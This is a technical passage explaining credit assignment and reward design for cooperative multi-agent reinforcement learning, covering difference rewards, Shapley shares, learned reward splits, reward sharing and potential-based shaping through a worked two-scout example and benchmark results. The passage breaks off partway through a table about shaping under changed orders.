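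More training won't help because each scout already gets the highest reward it can. Splitting up would lower the sum of the scouts' own rewards, as it would with the travel-cost reward.

*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment* offers a way to see what is missing. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team reward as a sum of parts, each of which depends on the actions of one subset of the agents. For the scouts, $G$ splits into each scout's own reward and a part that depends on the pair:

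| Sites of scouts 1 and 2 | Scout 1's own reward | Scout 2's own reward | Part for the pair | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| A, B | 3 | 2 | +2 | 7 |
| B, A | 2 | 3 | +2 | 7 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

The individual rewards leave out the fourth column, which is where all the value of coordination lies.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) states the general point as a theorem. Even with the best individual rewards, the agents may settle on an outcome that is not the best for the team. The paper only sketches a proof, for rewards that depend on each agent's own state and action. The theorem can only show that this may happen, because rewarding scout 1 only for A and scout 2 only for B also uses local rewards and leads to the best result.

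Credit assignment can also go wrong over several steps. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even when an agent's credit for the current step is correct, its action can change other agents' future rewards, as happens with the heating controllers in neighbouring zones.

With $G$ as the reward, only the two splits are stable. These are the right outcomes, but $G$ doesn't determine which scout should go to A and which to B. If both scouts are at A and switch at once, they both end up at B and $G$ drops from 2 to 0. Both then have a reason to go back to A, and the cycle can continue for as long as they keep switching together.

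### Mixing the two rewards

An obvious compromise is a weighted average of an agent's own reward and the team reward, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on its own. If the team reward is the sum of everybody's individual rewards, the mixture simplifies to

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j} r_j = r_i + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The agent's own reward keeps its full weight, and the other agents' rewards count for less. In the earlier example with 100 agents, $\lambda = 0.9$ reduces the standard deviation of the noise from about 5 to 0.5, so the agent needs about 2 tries of each action instead of 200. But the help or harm it does to the other agents also counts for only a tenth as much.

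The scouts' own rewards do not add up to $G$, so the formula does not apply to them, but a mixture still works if $\lambda$ is small enough. If scout 2 is at A, scout 1 receives $3\lambda + 2(1-\lambda) = 2 + \lambda$ at A and $2\lambda + 7(1-\lambda) = 7 - 5\lambda$ at B, so B is better when $\lambda$ is below 5/6. If scout 2 is at B, scout 1 always does better at A. The two splits therefore remain the only stable choices of site when $\lambda$ is below 5/6, and both scouts go to A when it is above 5/6. A designer can calculate this threshold in this example because the whole payoff table is known. In a larger environment, the safe range of $\lambda$ is usually unknown, and finding it requires training with several values and comparing the results.

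Pistonball, a test environment in the PettingZoo software library, shows how awkward the choice can be. Twenty pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball to the left wall, and each piston sees only itself, its immediate neighbours and the space above them. In an older version of its documentation, PettingZoo's *Pistonball* describes each piston's reward as

$$\lambda \times \text{local reward} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{team reward}.$$

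The local reward is half the number of pixels that the ball has just moved to the left, and only pistons near the ball receive it. The team reward is the percentage of the ball's initial distance to the wall that it has just covered, minus a time penalty of 0.1. If the ball started 300 pixels from the wall and now moves 5 pixels to the left, the local reward is 2.5 and the team reward is $1.67 - 0.1 = 1.57$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a piston near the ball receives about 2.03 and a distant one about 0.78.

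The two rewards are on different scales, so $\lambda$ alone does not determine how much each matters. If the ball had started 600 pixels away, the same movement would give a team reward of 0.73, while the local reward would still be 2.5.

The older documentation says that balancing the two "appears to be critical" to learning the game, and it calls the ratio a parameter of the environment, though its list of parameters doesn't include one. PettingZoo's source code now fixes $\lambda$ at 0, next to a developer's comment that "this was a bad idea", which gives no reason. The newer documentation describes a single reward for all the pistons, but *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) still gives the mixed formula. Anyone comparing published Pistonball results should check which reward the agents received.

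This doesn't show that mixing rewards is a bad idea in general. In Pistonball, both rewards are for moving the ball left, so they conflict much less than the scouts' rewards do. But a single fixed ratio weights all the other agents equally, whether or not the agent's actions can affect them.

### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

Le and Ta try to use separate rewards without losing the team objective. They begin with a comparison in Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents collect food. Each agent and piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their levels add up to at least its level. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the agents that collect a piece of food share its reward in proportion to their levels.

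Le and Ta trained agents on two of these tasks with MAPPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a central critic. With the team reward, the agents learned to cooperate in both tasks. With individual rewards, they could learn faster, especially in larger teams, but could also settle on a poor joint policy when the task required cooperation.

Their own method is the one described earlier, which selects rewards by time. For an action by agent $j$, the steps are:

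1. A *dependence graph* records which agents can affect which other agents' next states. The links can change as the agents move around.
2. The algorithm follows these links forward in time to find $T_{ji}$, the first step at which agent $j$'s action could have affected agent $i$. For agent $j$ itself this is 0, and for an agent that it never reaches, it is infinite.
3. The algorithm adds up agent $i$'s discounted rewards from step $T_{ji}$ onwards and leaves out the earlier ones.
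4. It repeats this for every agent $i$, adds the results together, and makes agent $j$'s action more or less likely accordingly.

As a formula, the part of agent $j$'s policy gradient that comes from agent $i$'s rewards is

$$\nabla_{\pi_j} J^i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_j(a^j_0 \mid s^j_0) \sum_{k \ge T_{ji}} \gamma^k r^i_k\Big],$$

where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and the gradient is the direction in which a small change of policy raises it fastest. Leaving out the early rewards does not change the average. The probabilities of agent $j$'s actions always sum to 1, so the factor $\nabla \log \pi_j$ averages to zero over those actions, and multiplying it by a reward that the action couldn't affect only adds noise. Suppose agent $i$ earns 1 at every step, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $T_{ji}$ is 3. The ordinary method multiplies the factor by a total of 10, while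 Le and Ta's method multiplies it by 7.29.

Le and Ta also compare how many samples the two methods need. Let $\Gamma$ be the sum, over all pairs of agents, of the largest expected value of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$. With $N$ agents, $\Gamma$ lies between about $N$, if no agent affects another, and $N^2$, if every agent immediately affects every other. The bound for the ordinary method contains a factor of $N^3$, and the bound for theirs has $N\Gamma$ instead. In a team of 100 agents who never affect each other, the new bound is about 100 times smaller. In a fully connected team, both bounds grow as $N^4$.

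These upper bounds compare what each method can guarantee and don't predict how long training will take. Both contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is $10^{12}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. They guarantee only that training reaches a point where small policy changes no longer help much. Under a further assumption, this point is an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can help the team much by changing only its own policy. A better joint policy may still exist, but several agents would have to change their policies together to reach it.

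In most environments the dependence graph isn't known in advance, so Le and Ta estimate it. They train one model to predict agent $j$'s action from agent $j$'s state, and another that is also given agent $i$'s state before and after the action. If the second model's predictions are clearly better, the action probably affected agent $i$, and the algorithm adds a link from $j$ to $i$.

### What the benchmarks show

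Le and Ta tested the estimated graphs on six foraging tasks. Three used the standard rewards. In the other three, at least two agents had to cooperate to collect any food, but only the agent with the highest level received the reward. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. IPPO is similar to MAPPO, but each agent has a critic that uses only that agent's observations.

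| Algorithm | Individual rewards | Team reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Averaged over two very different kinds of task, IPPO does almost equally well with individual rewards and the team reward. With the standard rewards, agents trained on individual rewards consistently did better. In one task with three agents and four pieces of food, every method that used the team reward struggled because rewards were rare. In a task with four agents and three pieces of food, MAPPO reached the best policy with the team reward, but more slowly and less reliably than with individual rewards.

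The result reversed on the winner-takes-all tasks. An agent with a lower level received no reward for helping, and learning from individual rewards failed in two of the three tasks. The rule did not affect the team reward, which is the same whichever agent is rewarded. If Le and Ta had chosen five standard tasks and one winner-takes-all task, individual rewards would probably have done much better than the team reward overall. The dependence-graph method stayed competitive on both kinds of task, which is the more useful finding.

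Le and Ta also built a navigation task in which a hub agent is responsible for covering all the landmarks and every other agent is penalised only for its distance to the nearest landmark. As with the scouts, two of these agents can earn their full individual reward at the same place. Le and Ta supplied the correct graph and added random noise to the rewards to make credit assignment harder. The team reward worked well for small teams but got worse as they grew, while individual rewards worked better in larger ones. The dependence-graph method did well at every size, though the known, sparse graph and added noise make this task particularly well suited to it.

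The dependence-graph method did not bring an overall improvement on SMAClite, a set of simulated battles. Individual rewards were based on the damage each agent caused, with a large bonus for a kill, which can encourage agents to steal kills from each other. In a battle of 25 units against 30, the team reward and the dependence-graph method both did better than individual rewards under MAPPO. In the "corridor" scenario, individual rewards and the dependence-graph method did better than the team reward. QMIX, a value-decomposition method that learned from the team reward, was consistently strong. MAPPO's training was unstable under all three kinds of reward, which Le and Ta attribute to poorly chosen settings, so these results are weaker evidence about the rewards.

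The method's main weakness is its assumption that an agent's local state reveals which other agents can affect it next. Le and Ta acknowledge that this is often untrue, since an agent may suddenly move in from outside the field of view. The weakness matters a good deal for hierarchies because links between subordinates that run through the commander may not show in either subordinate's local state.

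## Individual rewards that agree with the team objective

Le and Ta's 2026 method starts from the whole team's rewards and drops only those that an agent could not have affected. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a general theory of such subtractions at NASA's Ames Research Center about two decades earlier. In their theory, an agent that raises its own reward should also raise the team objective $G$, and its reward should respond mainly to its own action so that it can tell which action was better.

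### Agreement and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer call a reward "factored" when it agrees with the team objective. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes this as a reward whose increases always benefit the overall system. The exact condition is a little narrower, because it covers only changes that one agent makes alone. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two joint actions that differ only in what agent $i$ does. The reward $g_i$ agrees with $G$ if, for every such pair,

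$$g_i(z) > g_i(z') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad G(z) > G(z').$$

Learnability is a signal-to-noise ratio. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, give a formula that simplifies to

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a_i']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \operatorname{Var}(g_i \mid a_i)}}.$$

The numerator is the change in agent $i$'s average reward when it switches from one action to another. The denominator is the variation in its reward that remains when it keeps its action fixed, which comes from the other agents.

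The team reward agrees with $G$ because it is $G$, but its learnability is poor in a large team. In the earlier example, where each of 100 agents adds 1 or 0 to the total, the learnability is about 1/5. The scouts' own rewards, 3 for a trip to A and 2 for a trip to B, have infinite learnability because they never vary with the other scout's choice. But they do not always agree with $G$, because a scout gets more for going to A even when the other scout is already there.

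*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a system cannot, in general, have both full agreement and infinite learnability for all its agents. In the scout example, the better site for scout 1 depends on where scout 2 goes, so any reward that agrees with $G$ has to vary with something scout 1 does not control.

### The difference reward

Subtracting from $G$ any quantity that agent $i$'s action cannot change leaves a reward that agrees with $G$. The *difference reward* subtracts what $G$ would have been without the agent:

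$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $z_{-i}$ is the joint action with agent $i$ left out. The proof takes one line. If agent $i$ switches from $a_i'$ to $a_i$ and nobody else changes anything, the subtracted term is the same both times and cancels:

$$D_i(a_i, z_{-i}) - D_i(a_i', z_{-i}) = G(a_i, z_{-i}) - G(a_i', z_{-i}).$$

So the change in the agent's reward has the same size as the change in $G$, as well as the same sign.

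The scouts' difference rewards are the contributions calculated earlier. With scout 2 at A, scout 1 gets −1 for going to A and 4 for going to B. Choosing B instead of A therefore raises scout 1's reward by 5. It also raises $G$ by 5, from 2 to 7. The table gives the other cases, with learnability calculated for both scouts choosing at random.

| Scout 1's reward | Scout 2 at A: go to A | Scout 2 at A: go to B | Scout 2 at B: go to A | Scout 2 at B: go to B | Learnability |
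|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward $G$ | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Own reward | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | infinite |
| Difference reward | −1 | 4 | 5 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Difference from a trip to A | 0 | 5 | 0 | −7 | 0.24 |

The difference reward is barely more learnable than $G$ here (0.333 against 0.329), because most of the variation in scout 1's reward comes from the real value of its trip, which depends on scout 2. In the team of 100, where contributions add up, the subtraction removes the other 99 agents' contributions completely and raises learnability from 1/5 to infinity. Difference rewards help most in large teams where each agent affects only a small part of the result.

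The designer can also compare the agent's action with a default action instead of with the agent's absence. The last row of the table does this for scout 1, with a trip to A as the default. The gaps are still 5 and 7, so the reward still agrees with $G$, but it is noisier. Wolpert and Tumer's "Aristocrat" reward instead subtracts the average of $G$ over the agent's own possible actions. Under fairly mild approximations, no other subtraction gives higher learnability. For the scouts, that average is 4.5 when scout 2 is at A and 3.5 when it is at B. The Aristocrat reward is therefore always exactly 1.5 below the difference reward, so the extra work gains nothing here.

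In a hierarchy, the designer must also decide what the commander would have done without the agent. With scout 1 missing, a sensible commander would send scout 2 to A, for a result of 3, regardless of where scout 2 actually went. Subtracting 3 every time is safe, but it only shifts $G$ by a constant, so it removes no noise.

Agreement with the team objective covers only one agent's change at a time, so the scouts can still keep switching sites together, as they can with the team reward. Agents can also get stuck under a difference reward wherever they can get stuck under $G$. Suppose two robots can lift a box worth 10, but the box moves only if both try, and each robot that tries loses 1 for its effort. When both are idle, a robot that tries alone gets −1 under either reward, so neither reward gives it a reason to start.

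Difference rewards computed separately for each step can miss an action's later effects. Suppose scout 1 clears a road in the first step, which lowers $G$ by 1, and scout 2 uses the road in the second step to earn the team 6. To compute scout 1's reward for the second step, a designer might remove scout 1 from that step only. The road is already clear by then, so $G$ for that step is 6 with or without scout 1. Scout 1's total reward is therefore −1, even though its work raised the team's result by 5. The reward disagrees with the team objective because the subtracted term depends on scout 1's earlier action. To restore agreement, the designer has to replay the episode from the beginning without scout 1.

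### Results in packing, congestion and exploration

Wolpert and colleagues tried the idea on bin-packing, where 20 items have to go into as few bins as possible and each agent chooses the bin for one item. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.32 bins on average and agents with the team reward used 7.84. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, used 6.00. With difference rewards, 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result. With the team reward none did. (The agents learned from a smoothed version of the objective that favours full or empty bins, but the scores count bins.)

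In another test, 100 agents each picked three of four music formats and did better when their neighbours picked the same ones. Comparing each agent with a default that picked all four formats worked far better than comparing it with a default that picked none. Agents could not pick all four, so a useful default need not be a legal action.

Congestion shows most clearly what an own-share reward gets wrong. In the version of the "bar problem" that Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, use, 1,000 agents each choose one of ten nights to go out, and a night is most valuable with ten people. If $x_k$ agents come on night $k$,

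$$G = \sum_k x_k\, e^{-x_k/10}.$$

In the best plan, ten agents go on each of nine nights and the other 910 go on the tenth, which makes $G$ about 33.1. If each agent's reward is its own enjoyment, $e^{-x_k/10}$, an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing and would get 0.33 on any other night, so it moves. Everyone else on the crowded night has the same incentive, and the agents spread out until there are 100 on every night and $G$ is about 0.05. With the difference reward, an agent that moved first would get about −0.017, the change its move makes to $G$, so it stays. Colby and colleagues report that difference rewards led to almost ten times the performance of the team reward in this problem.

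Agogino and Tumer, in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008), studied rovers that observe points of interest in static and changing worlds, and whose movements sometimes go wrong. In Colby and colleagues' description of the rover task, an observation is worth the point's value divided by the squared distance, and $G$ counts only the closest observation of each point. If one rover's observation of a point is worth 5 and another's is worth 2, $G$ counts 5. The closer rover's difference reward is $5 - 2 = 3$ and the farther rover's is 0, which gives the farther rover a reason to look elsewhere. If each rover were rewarded for its own observations, the farther rover would receive 2 for duplicating work.

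Agogino and Tumer's main contribution was a way to visualise how well a candidate reward suits such a task before anyone trains agents on it. In the changing world, the method identified good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations. They also used it to design rewards around what the rovers could observe, which matters because the exact difference reward requires much more information.

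### What the counterfactual costs

A scout at A that sees only its own position and order cannot tell whether its difference reward is −1 or 5, so the reward is individual but not local. According to Colby and colleagues, computing the counterfactual, the value of $G$ without the agent, requires the states and actions of all the agents. It also requires the formula for $G$, which the agents usually don't have.

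A designer with a simulator can get around both obstacles during training. For a one-step problem with 100 agents, this takes 101 evaluations of $G$, one for the real outcome and one with each agent removed in turn. If actions have lasting effects, it can take 100 extra simulated episodes. Outside a simulator, the mission can't be rerun without scout 1, so someone has to estimate the result.

### Estimating the counterfactual from one agent's experience

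Colby and colleagues have each agent make that estimate itself. After every step, a central system broadcasts the value of $G$. Agent $i$ uses it to update a private model $\hat G_i(s_i, a_i)$, which predicts $G$ from the agent's own state and action. The agent then takes a fixed default state and action, $c_{s,i}$ and $c_{a,i}$, and computes

$$\hat D_i = G(s,a) - \hat G_i(c_{s,i}, c_{a,i}).$$

Learning from an estimated difference reward needs no more information than learning from the team reward. In the bar problem, agents learned much more slowly with the estimated reward than with the exact one, but ended up almost as good. With 10 rovers, the estimated reward did 23% better than the team reward and reached 88% of the exact reward's performance. With 100 rovers, it did 49% better than the team reward but reached only 79% of the exact reward's performance. By these figures, the exact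 reward beat the team reward by roughly 40% with 10 rovers and 90% with 100.

It is not obvious why the estimate works so well. The subtracted number is a prediction for one fixed action, so it does not change with the other agents' current actions. If scout 2 picks a site at random and scout 1's default is to stay at the base, scout 1 learns to subtract 2.5 every time. A trip to A then earns −0.5 or 4.5, which is exactly as noisy as $G$. Colby and colleagues explain that the estimate improves as the other agents' policies settle, because their usual behaviour is then close to their current behaviour. But by then there is also less noise to remove. Some of the benefit may come from centring rewards near zero, although Colby and colleagues did not test this.

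With the estimate, a rover's reward is also no longer guaranteed to agree with the team objective. Colby and colleagues trained the rovers by evolution, in which many candidate policies compete and each has its own model of $G$. Two candidates can therefore subtract different numbers, and the worse one may score higher. Across a million random situations, the sign of a rover's estimate matched the sign of the actual change in $G$ 94% of the time with 10 rovers and 78% with 100.

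### Critics that answer "what if"

If training is centralised, a critic can estimate the counterfactual. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, made this approach well known in 2018. It uses a central critic $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the team's return. To judge agent $i$'s action, the algorithm keeps the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ as they were, asks the critic about each action that agent $i$ could have taken, and subtracts the average, weighted by the agent's policy:

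$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

This is the Aristocrat subtraction with learned estimates in place of $G$. Because the critic predicts the whole future return, it can in principle credit scout 1 for clearing the road. The method needs no default action or second run of the simulator, but the critic's estimates must be accurate for actions the agents did not take, which may be combinations they have rarely tried. If those estimates are wrong, an action that lowers $G$ can look like an improvement.

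### Shapley shares

Difference rewards usually do not add up to $G$. When the scouts split up, their difference rewards are 5 and 4, which total 9, but $G$ is 7. Their Shapley shares are 4 and 3, which total 7.

Exact Shapley shares take a lot of computation. In a team of 20, each agent could join any of $2^{19}$ = 524,288 groups of the others. Wang and colleagues train a neural network to predict what an agent adds to a group, then average its predictions over a few random groups. The environment supplies only the team reward, so they train the network so that the agents' shares together predict the team's return. The agents use this network only during training.

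In a navigation task with three agents, sampling a single random group was nearly enough, since larger samples sped up learning but hardly changed the final performance. Wang and colleagues also simulated cars at road junctions. In the hardest version, with up to 20 cars at four junctions, their method avoided all collisions in 87.04% of episodes, compared with 85.33% for COMA and 64.99% for independent learners of a similar type. The lead over COMA is small, and the results table has no error bars. In a hunting task, predators closer to the prey tended to get larger learned shares, with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA. This is some evidence that the shares track contribution, although closeness is only a rough measure of it.

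The Shapley share works fairly well as a reward for the scouts. If scout 2 is at A, scout 1's share is 1 at A and 3 at B. If scout 2 is at B, scout 1's share is 4 at A and 0 at B. In both cases the share ranks scout 1's options in the same order as $G$. Learnability is 0.67, twice that of the difference reward. The noise is lower because half the weight in each share is on what the scout would have achieved alone, which does not depend on its partner.

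But that half can also make a scout's share disagree with the team objective. Suppose site B is farther away, with a travel penalty of 6, and covering both sites scores 13. With scout 2 at A, $G$ is 2 if scout 1 goes to A and $13 - 6 - 1 = 6$ if it goes to B. Scout 1's share at A is still 1. At B, it would score $4 - 6 = -2$ alone and add $6 - 3 = 3$ as the second to join, so its share is 0.5. Scout 1 therefore prefers A, as does scout 2 by the same reasoning, so both go there and $G$ is 2. Scout 1's difference reward would be −1 at A and 3 at B, so it would still favor B.

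Wang and colleagues argue that the team reaches its best total if each agent maximises its own share. Their derivation replaces the maximum of a sum with the sum of the maxima, which is valid only if the agents can reach their separate maxima together. They acknowledge that in practice their algorithm may stop at a local optimum. The altered example meets their condition that agents do at least as well together as apart (6 together, against 3 each alone), so that condition is not enough to guarantee that individual rewards agree with the team objective.

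### Learning to split a team reward

Zohar and colleagues take a more direct route when the environment gives only a team reward. Their algorithm, LOMAQ, trains one small network per agent to output an individual reward from that agent's state and action, and adjusts the networks until the outputs add up to the team reward:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i r_i^{\phi}(s_i,a_i) - r_{\text{team}}(s,a)\Big)^2\Big].$$

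This works only to the extent that the team reward is a sum of individual rewards. Zohar and colleagues tested it with two agents and one landmark, where the team earns 1 whether one or both agents cover the landmark. The learned rewards added up to 2 when both agents covered it. In the scout example, the best-fitting sum leads both scouts to go to A, as value decomposition did.

To deal with this, they add rewards for small groups of neighbouring agents and divide each group's reward equally among its members. This resembles the earlier split of $G$, which follows *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment* (2025). If each scout receives half of the pair's part on top of its own reward, the totals are 1, 3, 4 and 0, which are the Shapley shares.

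However, a good fit to the team reward does not determine how to divide it. When the pair reward carried no penalty, the networks for the two agents and the landmark assigned the whole team reward to it and left both individual rewards at zero, so they gave no information about what each agent had contributed. A small penalty on the pair reward fixed this.

LOMAQ then trains a separate value estimate for each piece, rather than having each agent maximise its own piece. Each agent scores its possible actions, and the estimates are built from these scores. A constraint ensures that raising any agent's score never lowers any of the estimates. If the task fits this constraint, each agent can pick its own highest-scoring action and the combination is the best one for the team. The scouts' task does not fit it, at least without orders, because a trip to A helps in one case and hurts in the other.

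In two tasks with 15 agents, LOMAQ reached the same policy with learned individual rewards as with rewards supplied by the environment, but slightly later. Both versions did much better than the other methods compared. Independent learners with the supplied individual rewards learned quickly but settled on a worse result. LOMAQ requires advance information about which agents can affect each other, and it assumes that these links never change. Le and Ta's method estimates the links during training, which makes it easier to use where agents move around.

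### Letting neighbours share rewards

Sometimes the environment already supplies individual rewards that add up to $G$, but they make the agents selfish. Yi, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), let each agent give part of its reward to its neighbours. Agent $j$ chooses weights $w_{ji}$ that add up to 1, and agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i^{w} = \sum_{j} w_{ji}\, r_j,$$

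where the sum runs over agent $i$ and its neighbours. Sharing moves rewards around without changing their total. Each agent has two policies in this method, called LToS. One picks the weights and learns from the team's total, while the other acts in the environment and learns from the shared reward. The agents need to exchange observations and rewards with their neighbours during training, but no central critic.

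In the "jungle" task used by Yi and colleagues, 20 agents look for food worth a reward of 1. An agent that attacks another gains 2 and its victim loses 4, so every attack lowers the team's total reward by 2. If the attacker keeps all of its own reward, attacking stops being worthwhile only when the victim passes more than half of its loss to the attacker. If every agent divides its reward equally among itself and three neighbours, an attack on one of them earns the attacker $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Learned sharing led to an average reward of 0.86 per step, against 0.71 with fixed weights and 0.66 without sharing. Yi and colleagues put the maximum at about 0.95.

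They also tested traffic signals at 36 junctions. With learned sharing, a vehicle waited for 0.58 red lights per junction on average, compared with 0.78 without sharing and 0.80 with fixed weights. The signals kept less of their own reward during rush hours, when one junction's queue has a greater effect on the next. On part of Shenzhen's road network, the average fell from 2.02 to 1.71.

The method is sensitive to the number of neighbours. In the jungle, the average reward was 0.86 with three neighbours, 0.66 with four and 0.80 with five, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning more weights. Sharing also does not guarantee agreement with $G$, except in the extreme case where all agents share their rewards equally and each receives $G$ divided by the number of agents.

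Sharing rewards also can't add value that the individual rewards omit, such as the scouts' gain from covering both sites. As long as scout 1 keeps any part of its own reward, it earns more by going to A than to B, however much reward scout 2 passes on.

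## Adding guidance without changing which behaviour is best

A reward can agree fully with the team objective and still be hard to learn from because it comes too late. Suppose scout 1 is already at A and scout 2 has to walk down a corridor to B, three steps away. Scout 2 receives a difference reward of 4 when it reaches B and nothing before then, and an untrained scout may wander for a long time before getting there. *Reward shaping* adds rewards along the way to guide learning.

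An obvious bonus is 2 points for every step closer to B and nothing for a step away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a scout one step from B gets $2 + 4 = 6$ for going in. But if it steps back, it loses nothing and can earn the bonus again. Doing this forever is worth

$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 9.47,$$

so the best policy is now to walk almost to B and then go back and forth just outside it.

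### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack one particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps left to B, so it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at B. The three steps towards B then give rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. A step back gives −0.7 from two steps away and −0.8 from one step away.

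Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^T$ goes to 0 and the total is the same. In the corridor, shaping therefore adds 3 to the return of every route.

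| Scout 2's route | Arrival reward only | With 2 points per step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to B | 3.24 | 8.66 | 6.24 |
| Turns back once after the first step | 2.62 | 9.01 | 5.62 |
| Goes back and forth outside B forever | 0 | 11.47 | 3.00 |

The simple bonus reverses the order of the routes, and the potential keeps it. Under the potential, a loop can collect a positive bonus but brings no net gain. Going from two steps away to one and back again earns $1.1 - 0.72 = 0.38$, but it also delays the remaining bonus, worth 2, by two steps, which lowers its value by $2 - 1.62 = 0.38$.

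Setting the final potential to zero matters because if the designer gave site A a higher final potential than site B, the last term would not cancel and the scouts would have an extra reason to finish at A.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other bonus based on transitions can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment therefore has to use this form.

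*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) draws on a result by Wiewiora that explains how shaping can help without changing which behaviour is best. A Q-learner with a fixed potential makes the same choices as an unshaped one that starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its value estimates for each state $s$, provided both have the same experiences and choose by comparing estimates within a state. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are promising. A good guess reduces the exploration needed, and the agent eventually corrects a bad one through experience.

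### Several agents, several equilibria

With several agents, each one may have no single best policy, because its best choice depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The scouts have two equilibria under the team reward, one for each way of splitting up.

Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping does not change the set of equilibria. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, and shaping shifts the value of all its policies by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. Each agent can have its own potential, and some can have none. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the same result and its converse for games where the agents' interests may conflict.

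The guarantee also applies to bad equilibria. If each scout's own reward is 3 at A and 2 at B, both still end up at A, whatever potential the designer adds.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. The two robots can lift a box worth 10 only if both try, and each loses 1 by trying. It is an equilibrium for both to try, and another for both to stay idle. If one robot tries with probability $p$, the other gains $10p - 1$ on average by trying, so it learns to try only if $p$ is above 0.1. If the robots first have to find the box, a potential that draws both of them to it can push $p$ above 0.1 early in training, and they then learn to lift, whereas a potential that draws one robot elsewhere can keep $p$ below 0.1, and they learn to stay idle.

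Devlin and Kudenko found in their experiments that shaping altered exploration and could change the joint policy the agents converged on. They also cite two earlier applications in which shaping made a better equilibrium more likely. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. The schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a distance from teammates or taking on particular roles, and could shorten learning.

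Designing a good potential requires some knowledge of the task. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko investigated taking this knowledge from a plan, so that an agent's potential rises as it completes the plan's steps. A commander that makes plans could supply potentials in the same way.

### A potential based on what the subordinate sees

A subordinate in a hierarchy rarely sees the full state, so a local shaping reward has to use $\Phi(o_i)$ instead of $\Phi(s)$. Most of the guarantee still holds because the cancellation works for any sequence of numbers. The total is now minus the potential of the first observation, which the subordinate's policy cannot affect. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies are best among those the subordinate can carry out with its observations, and the equilibria also stay the same. *Vision-Based Generic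 Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for agents with limited views.

Shaping can guide an agent poorly when the agent cannot see the full state. For example, if scout 2 cannot see that scout 1 has already taken B, a potential that rises towards B still draws scout 2 there. An algorithm that treats each observation as the full state may settle on a poor policy with or without shaping, and shaping can change which policy it settles on.

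*ARMS* goes further and replaces a rare reward with one that ranks all possible courses of events in the same order. It proves that this preserves the equilibria in partially observed games, but only if the environment is deterministic. When chance is involved, keeping the same ranking is not enough. For example, a certain 4 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5. If a new reward scores these outcomes 8, 0 and 10, their order stays the same, but the certain outcome is now better than the gamble.

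### When the commander changes the order

Suppose A and B are four steps apart and scout 2 starts halfway between them, with an order to go to B. Its potential is minus its distance to the site named in the order, so the state must include the order. Scout 2 takes one step towards B, and as it completes that step the commander changes the order to A. Its potential falls from −2 to −3 instead of rising to −1.

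| What scout 2 does | Correct shaping reward | Shaping reward without the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards B; the order changes to A | −0.7 | 1.1 |
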